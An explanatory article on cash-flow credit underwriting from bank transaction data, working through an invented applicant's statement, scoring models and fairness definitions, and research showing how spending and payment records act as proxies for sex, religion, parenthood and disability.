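# Can Credit Decisions Based on Consumer Transaction Data Be Neutral? How Spending, Income and Payment Records Stand In for Protected Characteristics

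## How a bank statement becomes a credit decision

In cash-flow underwriting, a lender bases credit decisions on the money that enters and leaves an applicant's bank account and the balance that remains. Lenders use this method alone or with a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects borrowing histories. The transaction data consists of dated entries, each with an amount, a short description and usually a category such as rent or groceries. The entries don't state the account holder's race, religion or sex, but many give clues to them. Lenders, regulators and researchers disagree about whether decisions based on such data can be neutral between groups. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of the record a lender uses and how.

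### One applicant's March

Nora is an invented applicant. She works in home care, her employer pays her every second Friday, and she asks an online lender for $3,000 to cover dental work. Her checking account has $312 at the start of March 2026, and the transactions from then on are listed below.

| Date | Description | Amount | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 6 | BRIGHTWAY HOME CARE PAYROLL | +$1,140 | $1,452 |
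| Mar 9 | RENT | −$900 | $552 |
| Mar 11 | PHARMACY | −$38 | $514 |
| Mar 12 | GROCERIES | −$126 | $388 |
| Mar 13 | CAR LOAN | −$265 | $123 |
| Mar 17 | LITTLE OAKS DAYCARE | −$180 | −$57 |
| Mar 18 | OVERDRAFT FEE | −$35 | −$92 |
| Mar 20 | BRIGHTWAY HOME CARE PAYROLL | +$1,140 | $1,048 |
| Mar 23 | CHILD SUPPORT | +$300 | $1,348 |
| Mar 25 | ELECTRICITY AND PHONE | −$160 | $1,188 |
| Mar 27 | ST BRENDAN CATHOLIC PARISH | −$40 | $1,148 |
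| Mar 30 | GROCERIES | −$148 | $1,000 |

Before the lender can use any of this, Nora has to agree to share it. She picks her bank from a list on the application page, logs in and consents. Letting a bank pass account data to another firm in this way is called open banking. In Britain and the European Union, a payments directive requires banks to take part. In the United States, it is mostly companies called data aggregators that fetch account records for lenders and budgeting apps. At least half of US consumers have come across the technology of one aggregator, Plaid, according to National Mortgage News' *Financial data network Plaid launches a consumer credit score*. Many people decline to share their data. ClearScore's *The future of the UK credit market* puts the consent rate in Britain at around 30%, a figure from the company's own credit marketplace.

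The data that reaches the lender has more gaps than the table suggests. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) built credit models from one aggregator's files and described in detail how they repaired the data. A first connection typically brings at least 90 days of transactions but only a single balance, so the modeller has to work out the balances for the other days. Undoing each entry in turn from Nora's $1,000 on March 30 gives a balance of −$92 on March 18. This works only if no transaction is missing, and the aggregator's updates can lapse after 90 days if the firm that Nora authorised stops asking for them. Accounts that an applicant never linked do not appear at all. Of the 750,266 consumers in the original files, Zhao and Cochran dropped about 90,000 because their account records were too poor. They dropped about 230,000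 more who lacked six months of steady use of a main checking account, defined as at least two deposits, five payments and $500 of spending in every 31-day window.

Banks word the description field differently, so the aggregator next runs models that assign each entry to a standard category. The scheme in the FinRegLab data had 64 categories, and the credit bureau Experian (2025) advertises more than 133 for its own product. Nora's payroll deposits would count as salary and the March 13 payment as a loan repayment. If she had moved money between two of her own accounts, the modeller would want to remove both entries, because they would otherwise inflate her income and her spending. Zhao and Cochran did this by looking for a debit and a credit of the same amount within three days of each other.

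### From entries to a score

A model cannot work with a list of this kind directly, or at least most of those in use cannot. The modeller first computes features, meaning single numbers that summarise some aspect of the account. Nora's March yields these, among many others:

- Money out divided by money in: $1,892 / $2,580, or 0.73.
- Closing balance divided by monthly outflow: $1,000 / $1,892, or 0.53.
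- Lowest balance: −$92.
- Days that ended below zero: three (March 17, 18 and 19).
- Returned payments: none, because the bank let the daycare charge through and billed her for the overdraft.
- Spending on childcare as a share of inflow: 7%.

It takes more than a month of records to establish that income is regular. Zhao and Cochran treated deposits as recurring if they exceeded $50, came at weekly, biweekly or monthly intervals, and occurred at least three times within some three-month period. Nora's two March paydays are too few to meet this test unless February's are included. Because banks differ in how often they resubmit a bounced payment and how much they charge for it, the FinRegLab models used the number of days on which such an event occurred, and ignored the number and size of the fees. Repeating the calculations for different account types and for windows of 30 to 365 days gave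 1,976 features.

Records of past borrowers determine which of these features matter, and how much. Zhao and Cochran looked at how people who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019 fared over the following twelve months. They counted a borrower as a defaulter if the account fell 90 or more days behind, the lender wrote it off or seized the collateral, or it ended in foreclosure or bankruptcy. A little over 2% of the 424,546 observations in the final sample ended in default. Training a model means finding the feature weights that best separate the defaults from the rest.

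The older and simpler method is logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds of default. With three features and weights made up for the purpose, it might look like this, where p is the probability of default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −4.0 + 0.20 × (days below zero) + 1.0 × (outflow / inflow) − 0.5 × (balance / outflow)

Nora's figures give −2.93, which corresponds to a default probability of about 5%. If her balance had stayed above zero all month and the other numbers were unchanged, the probability would be 2.8%. In the FinRegLab study, the logistic models that used account data typically kept 10 to 20 features. The study's other method, XGBoost, adds together a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. It can handle far more features and detect combinations of them, but it is harder to explain.

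The usual measure of such models is the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC cannot measure how the model would have done on people whom every lender turned down, since they have no repayment record to compare with. Lenders sometimes assign refused applicants an estimated outcome, and modellers still argue about how well that works.

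Finally, the lender turns the probability into a score and the score into a decision. Suppose it refuses anyone whose probability is above 4%. Nora then gets no loan because a daycare charge arrived three days before payday. A different lender might approve her at a higher interest rate or for $1,500. Plaid says lenders can use its cash-flow score, LendScore, for approvals, pricing and credit limits. Each score comes with standardised reason codes, which help a lender explain the result.

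### What a credit bureau does not have

A conventional credit score would use quite different facts about Nora. Bureau files record loans and credit cards, late payments, the share of available credit in use, recent applications, bankruptcies and debts in collection. Her file would probably include her car loan but, as Zhao and Cochran point out, rent, electricity and phone payments are often missing. It also has no record of her wages or how low her balance ran. Lenders usually update the file monthly, so it can be up to 45 days old when someone pulls the report. Switching to account data both helps and hurts Nora, because the lender sees that she pays her rent but also sees an overdraft.

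The case for using account data is strongest for people about whom credit bureaus have little or no information. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, produces no general score for a person whose accounts are all less than six months old or who has had no credit activity in the past six months. PYMNTS's *Lenders Find Creditworthy Borrowers Hiding in the Data* (2026) puts the number of US adults without enough recent credit history at roughly 25 million. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026), which reprints a Federal Reserve Board overview from the year before, names two groups who stand to gain: "credit invisibles", who have no score or a very limited history, and "invisible primes", who have low scores and short histories but are unlikely to default. The FinRegLab study provides little evidence on the first group because its sample included only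 people with both an existing loan account and a bank account. Only about 2,500 of them had no credit score, and Zhao and Cochran left them out because they were too few to analyse.

Transaction data also appeals to lenders because it is current. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) describes two people with the same number of missed payments. One had a bad year but has since paid everything on time, while the other is just starting to fall behind. A score that counts missed payments can treat them alike. Account data could separate them sooner, since a new job or a lost one shows up on a bank statement within weeks. A separate body of research examines how much approvals change in practice.

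### Balances alone, or the whole statement

Lenders that practise cash-flow underwriting do not all use the same columns of Nora's table. Consumer Compliance Outlook separates summary data, which give total inflows and outflows, from transaction-level data, which list individual entries by category. Zhao and Cochran made a similar distinction. Their basic features used amounts, dates, direction, balances and account types, but not the bank's descriptions or the aggregator's categories. They say some lenders may prefer to use only these features, because descriptions are messy and US lenders must tell refused applicants why they were refused. A basic feature such as a low balance is easy to give as a reason.

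The difference matters a great deal for neutrality. In a model with basic features, Nora's $40 on March 27 is an outflow like any other. With categories it becomes a charitable or religious donation, and with merchant names, a gift to a Catholic parish. Although Plaid has a commercial incentive as a vendor to play the problem down, its account of how it built LendScore warns lenders that merchant types, and even the frequency of certain kinds of payment, can unintentionally stand in for a protected class (Plaid, 2025).

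Products that combine bureau and account data multiplied in 2025 and 2026. Plaid launched LendScore in October 2025 and, according to its listing, LendScore 2 on October 6, 2026. FICO sells UltraFICO, which adjusts a person's existing FICO score using bank data that the person agrees to link. In November 2025, PYMNTS's *FICO and Plaid Add Cash Flow Data to Credit Scores* covered the announcement of an updated version built on Plaid's data. The checkout lender Affirm (2026) said in January that it had begun to use account balances and cash-flow trends for its cardholders who had linked a bank account or kept one with Affirm. These inputs are closer to the basic features than to a reading of the whole statement.

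Some of the largest firms have dropped most or all hand-made features and instead feed the sequence of transactions itself into transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-documented case is Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) explains how the bank's model, nuFormer, encodes a transaction. Nora's daycare charge would become a marker for money going out, one of 21 bands for the amount, the month, the day and the weekday, followed by the text LITTLE OAKS DAYCARE, cut into fragments. Nubank first trains the model to predict the next fragment in billions of such records, much as a language model predicts the next word. It then trains the model further, together with 291 conventional features that include bureau scores, to predict whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment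 six months on.

The AUC was 1.25% higher than the previous model's in relative terms, enough to raise a model from 0.800 to 0.810. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the gain a successful model update usually brings, and none of it came from new data. In a smaller test, the conventional features alone still predicted better than the transaction sequence alone, and the two together did best. Nubank now runs nuFormer for every customer in one of its markets, more than 100 million people. If fragments of a daycare's name help to predict late payment, training gives them weight without anyone at Nubank having to decide that childcare should count.

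Revolut, a British financial technology company, has built similar models using broader data. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include card payments with their merchant category codes, movements within the app, trades and messages from the company. In training, the models fill in items blanked out of users' histories, and so learn which kinds of payment tend to occur together. Credit scoring was one of six tasks on which PRAGMA beat Revolut's specialised models. The absolute size of the improvement is unknown because Revolut treats those figures as commercially sensitive, and the results come from tests on past data, not from live lending. In a survey of the field, *CADENCE* (2026) describes a Visa model of the same family, trained on six billion card transactions to predict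 the details of each cardholder's next one, including the merchant.

At an investor forum in May, Affirm (2026) presented a transformer for underwriting, trained on the company's own records of purchases and repayments, including the category, merchant and item. For a holiday purchase, the time between booking and departure, relative to the length of the loan, is a strong signal of repayment. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reported that by September the model was live at US checkouts and approving people whom its predecessors had declined, some of them without a FICO score. According to that report, the model learns from the order and timing of events in a consumer's credit history. Affirm announced its use of linked bank accounts separately, so the launch is stronger evidence that sequence models have reached everyday US lending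 than that they use bank statements there.

Such models remain the exception. Braithwaite and colleagues write that most lenders still compress transactions into hand-designed features and train decision trees on those features.

### Protected characteristics and proxies

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids lenders to discriminate on. The list varies by country. US credit law covers race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance, among others; British equality law also covers disability. A proxy is a permitted variable, or a combination of permitted variables, that carries information about such a trait.

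Nora's gift to the parish is a proxy for religion, since most people who give to a Catholic parish are Catholic. But the three-feature formula above does not use the recipient of a payment, so a Catholic and a Muslim with the same flows and balances would get the same score. Catholics as a group might still fare worse with this lender if their balances were lower on average. Finding out whether they do requires comparing outcomes between groups.

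Under US law, a lender can discriminate through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose, as when a lender that wants fewer Muslim customers marks down anyone who gives to a mosque. Disparate impact doesn't require intent. A rule that mentions no group, such as refusing everyone whose balance was below zero on three days in a month, has a disparate impact if it turns away one group much more often than another and the lender lacks a sufficient justification. British and EU law have a related concept called indirect discrimination.

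## What "neutral" can mean, and the case that data never is

Much of the argument over neutrality grew up around the slogan "all data is credit data." Douglas Merrill, a former chief information officer at Google who had founded the Los Angeles lending-technology company ZestFinance, said this in a 2012 newspaper interview, adding that lenders had yet to learn what to do with the data. *All Data is Credit Data* (Rosamond, 2016) quotes the remark and Merrill's explanation. Google had learned to judge a web page by its grammar, its typeface and the date someone made or edited it, as well as by its text, and Merrill thought a lender could judge a borrower by similarly indirect signs. Privacy International's *Case Study* quotes a softer version, that all data "should be" credit data.

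Merrill presented the idea as a matter of fairness. American Banker's *ZestFinance Aims to Fix Underwriting for the Underbanked* reported his belief that payday lenders charge so much because they have to assume their customers won't repay. He argued that a conventional model with ten variables penalizes anyone for whom one is wrong, and that thousands of signals could correct the error. His example in a 2012 talk was his sister-in-law, a single mother of three who worked and studied full-time, and for whom a flat tyre could start a slide into debt.

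An early objection came from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose blog post *The creepy mindset of online credit scoring* (mathbabe, 2013) attacks Merrill's claim to know applicants as people through thousands of facts about them, and complains that all of it was legal. Academic critics followed. *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data* (Hurley and Adebayo, 2016) uses the slogan as a name for an approach in which start-ups mix bureau data with thousands of details of people's lives online and offline. Hurley and Adebayo feared "creditworthiness by association", where an applicant's family, religion or friends determine whether a loan is affordable. They also warned that a model might combine harmless-looking data points into a stand-in for race or sex without anyone intending it, and that a single "objective" score could hide a lender's subjective policy.

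Aitken (2017), in *All data is credit data*, criticised the promise of inclusion, arguing that projects to score people without credit files turn "the unbanked" into a category for lenders to sort and segment. *All Data Is Not Credit Data* (Rodriguez, 2020), a law-review note on mortgages, argued that US housing law had a gap where algorithms disadvantage people of colour.

Most of these critics were writing about stranger data than Nora's bank statement. ZestFinance, then called ZestCash, used cookies to see whether applicants read the terms and conditions carefully. In *Knowing the Score*, Robinson and Yu (2014) classed such inputs as "fringe" alternative data, whose accuracy and fairness nobody had yet publicly demonstrated. They were more hopeful about "mainstream" alternative data, such as monthly bill payments, which resemble what credit bureaus already hold. In Nora's bank statement,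 the rent and electricity payments look like mainstream data, but the names of the places where she spends money are closer to the fringe kind.

Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023) later gave the warning that applies most directly to bank records. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*, they found, from the bank accounts of loan applicants in Britain, that spending and payment patterns could predict personal traits missing from the data. They cautioned lenders against hastily adopting the view that "all data is credit data".

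### Four claims in one phrase

Critics who say that data is never neutral may mean any of four things: that records carry past inequality forward, that people choose what to record and what to predict, that the records cover some groups better than others, or that the resulting decisions hurt some groups more. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

A record can reflect past inequality even when every entry is correct. Robinson and Yu accept that standard credit scores accurately reflect differences in credit risk between racial groups, and they trace those differences to social disparities and years of bias. Rodriguez describes how this happens with two components of a FICO score. Payment history doesn't distinguish between types of loan, so a borrower whom lenders steered into a subprime mortgage, with its higher interest and default rates, is more likely to have missed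 payments on record. The score also depends on how much of their available credit a person uses. A $900 debt uses 90% of a $1,000 card limit but 30% of a $3,000 limit, and lenders have historically given people of colour less credit.

The damage can then compound. Rosamond points out that a high interest rate makes a loan harder to manage, so a prediction of default can help cause one. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* assumes that credit reports and scores contain no errors, and still finds cycles that push more and more risk onto economically vulnerable borrowers, so cleaning the data would not answer this objection. The objection is about where differences in risk come from and who ought to pay for them, not about whether today's lender treats anyone differently.

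People make choices that shape a credit model before it runs. In the FinRegLab study, a borrower counted as a defaulter at 90 days late, so someone who fell 60 days behind after losing shifts and then caught up counted as a success. A lender that drew the line at 30 days would train its model on a different set of defaults. Lenders also choose what to measure. Rodriguez opens with Rachelle Faroul, a Black woman with good credit who earned about $60,000 a year teaching programming. In 2016 a Philadelphia mortgage company turned her down because her contract income was inconsistent. One refusal can't establish a pattern, but a model that scores applicants higher for regular deposits applies the same preference to everyone.

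Society also chooses which predictive facts a lender may use. Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, note that US law bars lenders from considering race or sex even where these might correlate with repayment. Their main example is medical debt. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, finalised a rule to remove medical bills from credit reports, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that July. The bureau maintained that such debts predict little, and bankers disputed its reading of the evidence. Kesari and Verstraete think the real basis for the rule was the moral view that people should not lose access to credit because they fell ill. Credit data therefore reflect a judgement whether medical debt is included or left out. That judgement need not favour the powerful, since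 in this case the regulator used it to protect people whom the data would have hurt.

The complaint about coverage is a narrower, statistical one. Kim and colleagues explain that a model reduces its total error most by fitting the majority, which often leaves minorities with a higher error rate. Bank records also have gaps, such as what people buy with cash.

Merrill gives a clear example of unequal effects in PYMNTS's *Machine learning is the answer to the financial inclusion problem*. He describes a lending model whose inputs included mileage and whether the applicant lived in a particular state. Neither input looked like a sign of race, but together they stood in for it, and the model approved significantly fewer minority applicants. Nobody could work out why until they used tools for explaining such models. Angel Lin of the Greenlining Institute, a US campaign group, makes a similar point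 about liquor stores. People in a neighbourhood with few grocers may shop at a liquor store because little else is nearby, so a model that marks them down for it is in effect penalising them for where they live.

Still, any unequal effect needs to be checked for case by case, because a model may give no weight to even an entry as revealing as Nora's gift to the parish.

### The case for scoring everyone by the same rule

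A formula that refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 4% is neutral in at least one sense that matters to applicants, because it gives two people with identical records the same answer. Lending used to work differently. *Fairness and Accountability for Algorithms in Financial Services* (Wrapp and Maurer, 2020) begins its history with the Mercantile Agency, which the New York silk wholesaler Lewis Tappan set up in 1841. Its attorneys filled their reports on traders' capital, capacity and character with anecdotes and local rumour. After the Great Depression, appraisers for the Federal Housing Administration denied federally supported loans to homebuyers in Boyle Heights, Los Angeles, and gave the district's racial mix as the reason.

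Loan data sometimes exposed such judgements. A 1941 National Bureau of Economic Research study of 7,200 loans found that women seemed less risky to lend to than men, which puzzled some credit executives. Later, behavioural data became the official remedy for prejudice. Kesari and Verstraete quote the historian Kenneth Lipartito, who argues that a lender accused of marking down women or African Americans could defend itself by pointing to a score based mostly on patterns of credit use. Cochran, in *The Next Frontier*, summarises research suggesting that replacing loan officers' judgement with scoring tended to reduce default losses and make treatment more consistent. Rodriguez also grants that a well-built model can be fairer than a person.

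Consistency is worth having, but it is a weak guarantee on its own, because a lender could apply the rule "refuse anyone who gives to a mosque" identically to everybody.

A better defence of account data is that it measures things relevant to repayment. Nora's wages and rent help show whether she can afford to repay $3,000, and they are on record even if no lender has approved her before. Despite their warnings, Kim and colleagues write that traditional credit scores rely on static, outdated data and often miss the behaviour that comes before financial trouble.

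But people can easily misjudge how closely a variable relates to ability to repay. Kesari and Verstraete imagine a model that links breakfast to creditworthiness. Someone will soon suggest that coffee drinkers pay their bills on time because they are more alert, which will sound reasonable whether or not it's true. Similarly, an overdraft three days before payday could mean that Nora is careless or that her daycare bills on an awkward date. A lender can only find out which explanation predicts better by checking repayment records.

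Defenders of account data can also point to flaws in the credit scores it would replace. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate than the score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better. This finding concerns models and bears only indirectly on bank records, but it undermines the idea that the existing score is a neutral baseline.

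Rodriguez also cites an analysis by Reveal, an investigative newsroom, of 31 million US mortgage records from 2015 and 2016. Black applicants were almost three times as likely as white applicants to be refused a conventional home-purchase loan, after Reveal controlled for several economic and social factors. Lenders replied that information missing from the public records, such as credit scores, explained the gap. If they are right, the gap arose through the same scores that account data would supplement.

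Transaction data can improve on a bureau score without being neutral, though. Aggarwal (2023), in *When All Data Is Credit Data*, a thesis on the British market, calls the promise of wider access credible but strictly bounded. Better prediction can bring in people lenders used to refuse. It can also help lenders tailor prices more precisely to lower-income customers, or direct the new affordable credit to people already well off.

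### Four meanings of "neutral"

The two sides often use "neutral" to mean different properties of a score. To state these exactly, let G be an applicant's group, S the score and Y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment).

- No protected input: the lender computes S from data that leave out G. This is fairness through unawareness, and anyone with a list of the model's inputs can check it.
- No information about the trait: knowing S doesn't help anyone to guess G, so P(G | S) = P(G). Every group then has the same spread of scores.
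- No weight on the trait beyond credit risk: data that happen to indicate G may move S only as far as they help to predict Y. The usual check is calibration within groups, which means that P(Y = 1 | S, G) is the same for every G. People with the same score then default at the same rate whichever group they belong to.
- Equal outcomes or error rates: the lender approves the same share of each group, or makes mistakes at the same rate in each. One version requires P(refused | Y = 0, G) to be the same for every G, so that good payers run an equal risk of refusal.

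A rule against protected inputs is stricter in one way than a rule allowing weight only for credit risk, because it excludes race as an input even if race would improve the prediction. It is much looser in another, because it permits any proxy. Merrill's model with the mileage and the state could have met this rule while giving weight to race through the combination of the two.

### Why one score cannot meet them all

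Suppose a score sorts people into a low band, where 2% default, and a high band, where 20% do. These rates hold for both of two groups, and the lender never sees which group anyone is in. Group A has 80% of its members in the low band and group B has 60%. The lender refuses everyone in the high band. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the low band (approved) | 800 | 600 |
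| Of these, would repay | 784 | 588 |
| People in the high band (refused) | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, would repay | 160 | 320 |
| All good payers | 944 | 908 |
| Share of good payers refused | 17% | 35% |
| Default rate of the whole group | 5.6% | 9.2% |

This score has no protected input, and each band means the same risk for members of either group. But it carries information about group membership, because 400 of the 600 people in the high band, or 67%, belong to B. Outcomes are also unequal, since the lender approves 80% of A and 60% of B and is about twice as likely to refuse a good payer from B as one from A.

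The gap comes from the groups' different shares in the high band, not from a mistake in the score. If h is the share of a group in the high band, the group's default rate is 0.02 + 0.18h, and the lender refuses a share of its good payers equal to 0.80h / (0.98 − 0.18h). Both rise with h, so a group with a higher default rate must also have a larger share of its good payers refused, as long as each band has the same default rate in every group and the lender refuses the high band.

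The lender could keep the score and equalise the refusals by approving about 208 of the 400 people from B in the high band, of whom about 42 would default, while still refusing everyone from A with the same score. That means asking applicants which group they belong to and treating them differently because of it, which in the United States invites a claim of disparate treatment. Alternatively, the lender could rework the score until both groups had the same share in each band. But B's overall default rate would still be 9.2% and A's 5.6%, so in at least one band people from B would default more often than people from A, and the score would no longer be calibrated.

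Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related result the same year. Unless the groups default at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly, a lender whose score is calibrated for both groups cannot refuse the same share of good payers in each group and also approve the same share of eventual defaulters. In the example, the lender refuses a larger share of B's good payers but approves a larger share of A's eventual defaulters (29%, compared with 13% of B's).

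To this extent, a proof supports the claim that data is never neutral. When default rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, the lender has to give up some kind of neutrality, and more records of the same sort wouldn't settle which. That is a policy choice, and Hurley and Adebayo worried that a single score would conceal it. However, the proof takes the default rates as given. It doesn't show whether B defaults more because its members earn lower wages or because earlier lenders charged them more, or whether actual applicants resemble A and B at all. It also doesn't show whether a particular model relies on a proxy.

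It also doesn't determine the size of the gap. Suppose that of the 400 people from B in the high band, 200 have steady wages and badly timed bills, like Nora, and default at 5%, while the other 200 default at 35%, so the average is still 20%. If a new feature in the bank records separates them and the lender approves the 5% group, it now refuses 130 of B's 908 good payers, or 14%, which is lower than the 17% for A. Whether real borrowers' bank records contain such features has to be measured. Calibration alone wouldn't reveal that one was missing, because the coarser score was also accurate for both groups. A lender could therefore leave the feature out on purpose and still pass the test.

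## How spending and payments reveal sex, disability, parenthood and race

Nora's lender never asked whether she has children, but the $300 marked CHILD SUPPORT and the daycare charge on her bank statement make it almost certain that she does. She is probably a woman, because most people who receive child support are mothers, and her gift to the parish means she is probably Catholic. A lender with thousands of statements can train a model to predict characteristics like these, often without such explicit entries.

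Removing a protected trait from a dataset does not remove the information, because other variables can correlate so closely with membership of the protected group that they encode it again. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on this problem, which computer scientists call "redundant encodings". One of the paper's examples is a study that accurately predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friendships. In bank records, transfers between individuals are something like a list of friends.

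### Single entries, habits and timing

Transaction data reveals a protected characteristic most clearly when a single entry is enough to identify it. Britain pays separate benefits for disability, caring and children, which appear on recipients' bank statements. A donation to a mosque or a regular transfer to family abroad can be nearly as clear. The absence of such entries is much less informative. A disability payment is good evidence of a disability in the household, but many disabled people receive none, and a churchgoer who gives cash leaves only a withdrawal on the record. These entries are also the easiest signals to remove, because a lender can exclude their categories from its model.

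Spending habits are less conclusive evidence but much more common. In the study of British loan applicants cited earlier, Kim and colleagues found that applicants who received disability payments spent an average of £540 a month on groceries and those who received child payments spent £494, compared with £418 for all women and £217 for 18- to 21-year-olds. Individual spending varied too much for these averages to identify anyone, with a standard deviation of £287 among women alone. The researchers also found that women tended to spend more on fashion and beauty, use "buy now, pay later" loans more and gamble less.

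Timing gives clues to protected characteristics even when the lender ignores what people buy. One measure in the study is volatility, which runs from 0 for an amount that never changes to 1 for an extremely erratic one. It equals v / √(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the monthly amounts divided by their mean, so a salary whose standard deviation is half its mean has a volatility of 0.45. Salary volatility averaged 0.43 among applicants aged 18 to 21 and fell steadily to 0.26 among those in their early fifties. It averaged 0.32 among all women and 0.50 among people receiving carers' benefits.

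Carers stand out much less if the lender measures total income rather than salary. The volatility of their total income was 0.32, the same as for women in general, presumably because benefits arrive on schedule even when wages do not. A modeller who uses salary instead of total income therefore makes carers easier to identify, probably without knowing it.

Another measure, burstiness, describes how unevenly purchases are spaced. It equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), where r is the standard deviation of the gaps between purchases divided by the mean gap. It is −1 for perfectly regular purchases, 0 for random timing and close to 1 for someone who alternates between sprees and long pauses. For flexible spending, such as meals out and clothes, burstiness averaged 0.38 among the youngest applicants and 0.30 among those over 60. A lender that discards merchant names and categories loses most of the clues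 in Nora's purchases, but it can still calculate the volatility of income and the burstiness of overall spending from dates and amounts.

### How weak signals add up

If a feature has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same standard deviation in each of two groups, and the group averages are d standard deviations apart, its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a d of about 0.18. Given one male and one female applicant, someone using this weak clue to guess which was the woman would be right 55 times in 100.

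If n such features are independent of one another within each group, the best way to combine them is to add them up, which puts the groups d√n standard deviations apart. With 50 features, the distance is 0.178 × 7.07, or 1.26, and the AUC is 0.81, which makes for a fairly good guess even though each feature is almost useless alone.

Real features are correlated. An applicant whose balance is below zero on many days will usually also have a low minimum balance and some overdraft fees, so the second and third facts add little to the first. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ within each group, and the groups differ in the same direction on every feature, the distance shrinks to d√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The table compares independent features with features whose correlation is only 0.1.

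| Number of features, each with an AUC of 0.55 | Combined AUC if independent | Combined AUC with correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

With the correlation, no number of extra features can raise the AUC above about 0.65 unless they measure something new. Slides from a later presentation of the Edinburgh work, Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos's *The double-edged sword of Big Data and AI for the disadvantaged*, report widely varying correlations. The share of months in which an applicant could absorb a £100 expense had a correlation of −0.59 with the share of months in overdraft, so these two features largely repeat each other. Gambling expenditure had almost no correlation with overdrafts (−0.01) and a correlation of −0.12 with being a woman. The latter would correspond to an AUC of about 0.57 if gambling expenditure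 were normally distributed. Most people gamble little and a few gamble a lot, so this figure is only a rough indication of how weak a typical clue is.

### What the Edinburgh researchers did

Savina Kim, Galina Andreeva and Michael Rovatsos got their data from a British online lender that lends £500 to £1,000, mainly to public-sector workers. The lender checks whether applicants can afford a loan by looking at their current accounts through open banking, and requires no credit score. In February 2022 it gave the researchers more than 180 million transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied in the previous two years. Kim and colleagues kept applicants with at least six months of complete records and at least ten transactions a month.

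The researchers built over 100 features from transactions that a third-party algorithm had already sorted into 56 categories. The features covered income, spending by category, the timing measures above, overdrafts and bounced payments, balances, insurance and savings, benefits, and the use of cards and loans. The main aim was to predict financial vulnerability, and the researchers defined six indicators of it. One was a median balance too low to absorb a £100 shock in most months, which applied to 48% of applicants. Another was an average of at least one returned direct debit a month, which applied to 28%. A direct debit is a payment that a company collects from an account by prior agreement, and the bank returns it if the account doesn't have enough money.

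The researchers then applied the same methods to personal traits. The lender had recorded each applicant's sex for identity checks, though it does not use sex in credit decisions. It had no record of disability, parenthood or caring, so they counted people as having these traits if the matching benefit appeared in their accounts.

For each trait they trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest classifiers. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random portion of the data. They trained on 80% of the applicants, using equal numbers with and without the trait, and tuned the settings by tenfold cross-validation. They tested on the other 20%, in their natural proportions, over a window three months later. This guards against a model that has only memorised particular people or one season's spending.

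| Trait | Share of applicants | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest | AUC, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74% | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.917 |
| Has a child (receives child payments) | 37.5% | 0.824 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| Has a disability (receives disability payments) | 8% | 0.796 | 0.885 | 0.864 |
| Is a carer (receives carers' payments) | 2.5% | 0.895 | 0.945 | 0.918 |

The same methods reached an AUC of 0.903 for predicting who could not absorb a £100 shock and 0.884 for predicting returned direct debits, so in this sample a person's sex was about as easy to predict as their financial trouble. Even logistic regression, which lenders have used for decades, did well.

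Kim and colleagues conclude that fairness through unawareness is "futile". The results support part of that conclusion, at least for sex, because leaving sex out of the inputs did not remove the information from the data. But an AUC of 0.917 is suspiciously high for a set of weak clues. Under the formula above, reaching it would take about 120 independent features with an AUC of 0.55 each. There are only slightly more than 100 features, and they overlap, so some of them must be much stronger.

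### What the models had to go on

The feature "has a child" accounted for 0.611 of the total importance in the XGBoost model for predicting sex, and no other feature had more than 0.013. Importance measures how much a feature contributes to the splits in the model's decision trees, and the values for all features sum to 1.

In this study, "has a child" means that child payments arrive in the account. Only one person can claim Child Benefit for each child, usually the mother. The published correlation of 0.362 between being a woman and having a child, together with the frequency of each trait, implies that about 48% of the women in the sample received child payments, compared with only about 8% of the men. Many fathers must therefore count as childless. The model identified who claims the benefit, which reflects the benefit system as much as spending.

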